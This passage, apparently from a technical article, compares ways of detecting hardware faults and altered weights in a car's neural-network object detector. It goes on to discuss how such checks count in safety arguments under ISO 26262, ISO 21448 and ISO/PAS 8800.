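| Temporary error in one live frame | Almost always miss it | Detects it if the outputs differ enough | Detect it in convolutions | Detect it if a value is extreme | Not designed for it |
| Broken multiplier | Detect it if a test exercises it | Detects it if the outputs differ enough | Detect it when a total is wrong | Detect it if a value is extreme | Not designed for it |
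| Small change in one copy of the weights | Detect it if an output leaves its tolerance | Detects it if the outputs differ enough | Detect it if the checksums are older than the change | Usually miss it | Not designed for it |
| Error present when engineers recorded the answers | Miss it | Misses it | Miss it | Miss it | May flag some of the scenes |
| Hidden trigger planted before approval | Miss it | Misses it | Miss it | Usually miss it | May flag an odd input |
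| Unfamiliar scene | Miss it | Misses it | Miss it | Usually miss it | Designed for it, but unreliable |
| Reported or typical cost | 3% at one test a second, 100% at one per frame | At least 100% | 6–23% more time | About 0.5% more operations | Varies widely |

Checksums and range limits can detect most of the random hardware faults that a stored image can, and they run on every frame. Stored images have a clearer advantage when a correctly signed update misbehaves on the car's own chip. The update may pass the checksums and limits that came with it but fail to produce an expected output that engineers have verified separately. Stored images also test the path from the prepared image to the final list of objects, including steps that checksums leave out.

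A system can combine a check that takes little computing time with one that takes more. Köylü and colleagues suggest running their activity detector all the time, which adds less than 2 per cent to computing time, and running the stored reference image only after an alarm. The activity detector raised a false alarm on 1.6 per cent of images for AlexNet, which would be about one every two seconds at 30 images per second. Running the reference image would show that these alarms were false, but it could also make a real temporary error look like a false alarm if the error had already disappeared. The combination would still miss any fault that didn't trigger the activity detector.

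### Credit in a safety argument

Carmakers justify a design with a safety argument, a structured set of claims with evidence for each. Geissler and colleagues sketch one for range limits, in which the probability of harm from one type of fault is

P(loss) = P(failure) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))].

The total risk is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by the severity of the harm. The formula is a good approximation only if detection and mitigation both nearly always work. If both always failed, it would give twice the probability of the fault. For a behaviour-integrity check, P(detection) is the share of dangerous faults caught in time, and P(mitigation) is the chance that the car then reaches a safe condition.

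Three standards are relevant to how much a check can contribute to such an argument. None sets a fixed amount of credit for passing a set of stored driving scenes, so the carmaker has to justify the amount it claims.

The check counts most directly toward ISO 26262, because that standard deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. A carmaker can count the check as a diagnostic test if it can show which hardware faults the check detects. A 95 per cent result for multipliers is not enough to meet the standard's lowest target for single-point faults, 90 per cent, because that target covers all the safety-related hardware, with each part weighted by how often it fails.

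The credit also depends on timing. A check run while driving can count towards these targets only if the car can detect the fault and react within the fault-tolerant time interval. A startup check is usually too infrequent for that, but it can count towards finding latent faults, for example in a backup processor that the car hasn't needed yet. Neither check counts towards detecting a temporary error that disappears before the check runs.

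ISO 21448, published in 2022, concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector failing to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. Passing the check is almost no evidence against such hazards, because the stored scenes are the same every time. The check can still indirectly support the argument that the car is safe. Before release, the carmaker gathers evidence from simulation and road tests that the approved network drives acceptably. That evidence applies to a customer's car only if its network still behaves like the approved one, which the check helps to confirm for the inputs it uses.

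ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, connects the other two standards to how engineers develop learned modules. It covers training data, testing, the safety argument, and monitoring after release. A behaviour-integrity check could provide evidence that the network remained intact through conversion and installation on the car's chip, and the carmaker could use its results in the monitoring. To use the check this way, the carmaker would need to document where the expected outputs came from, why the tolerances are safe, and which injected faults the check missed.
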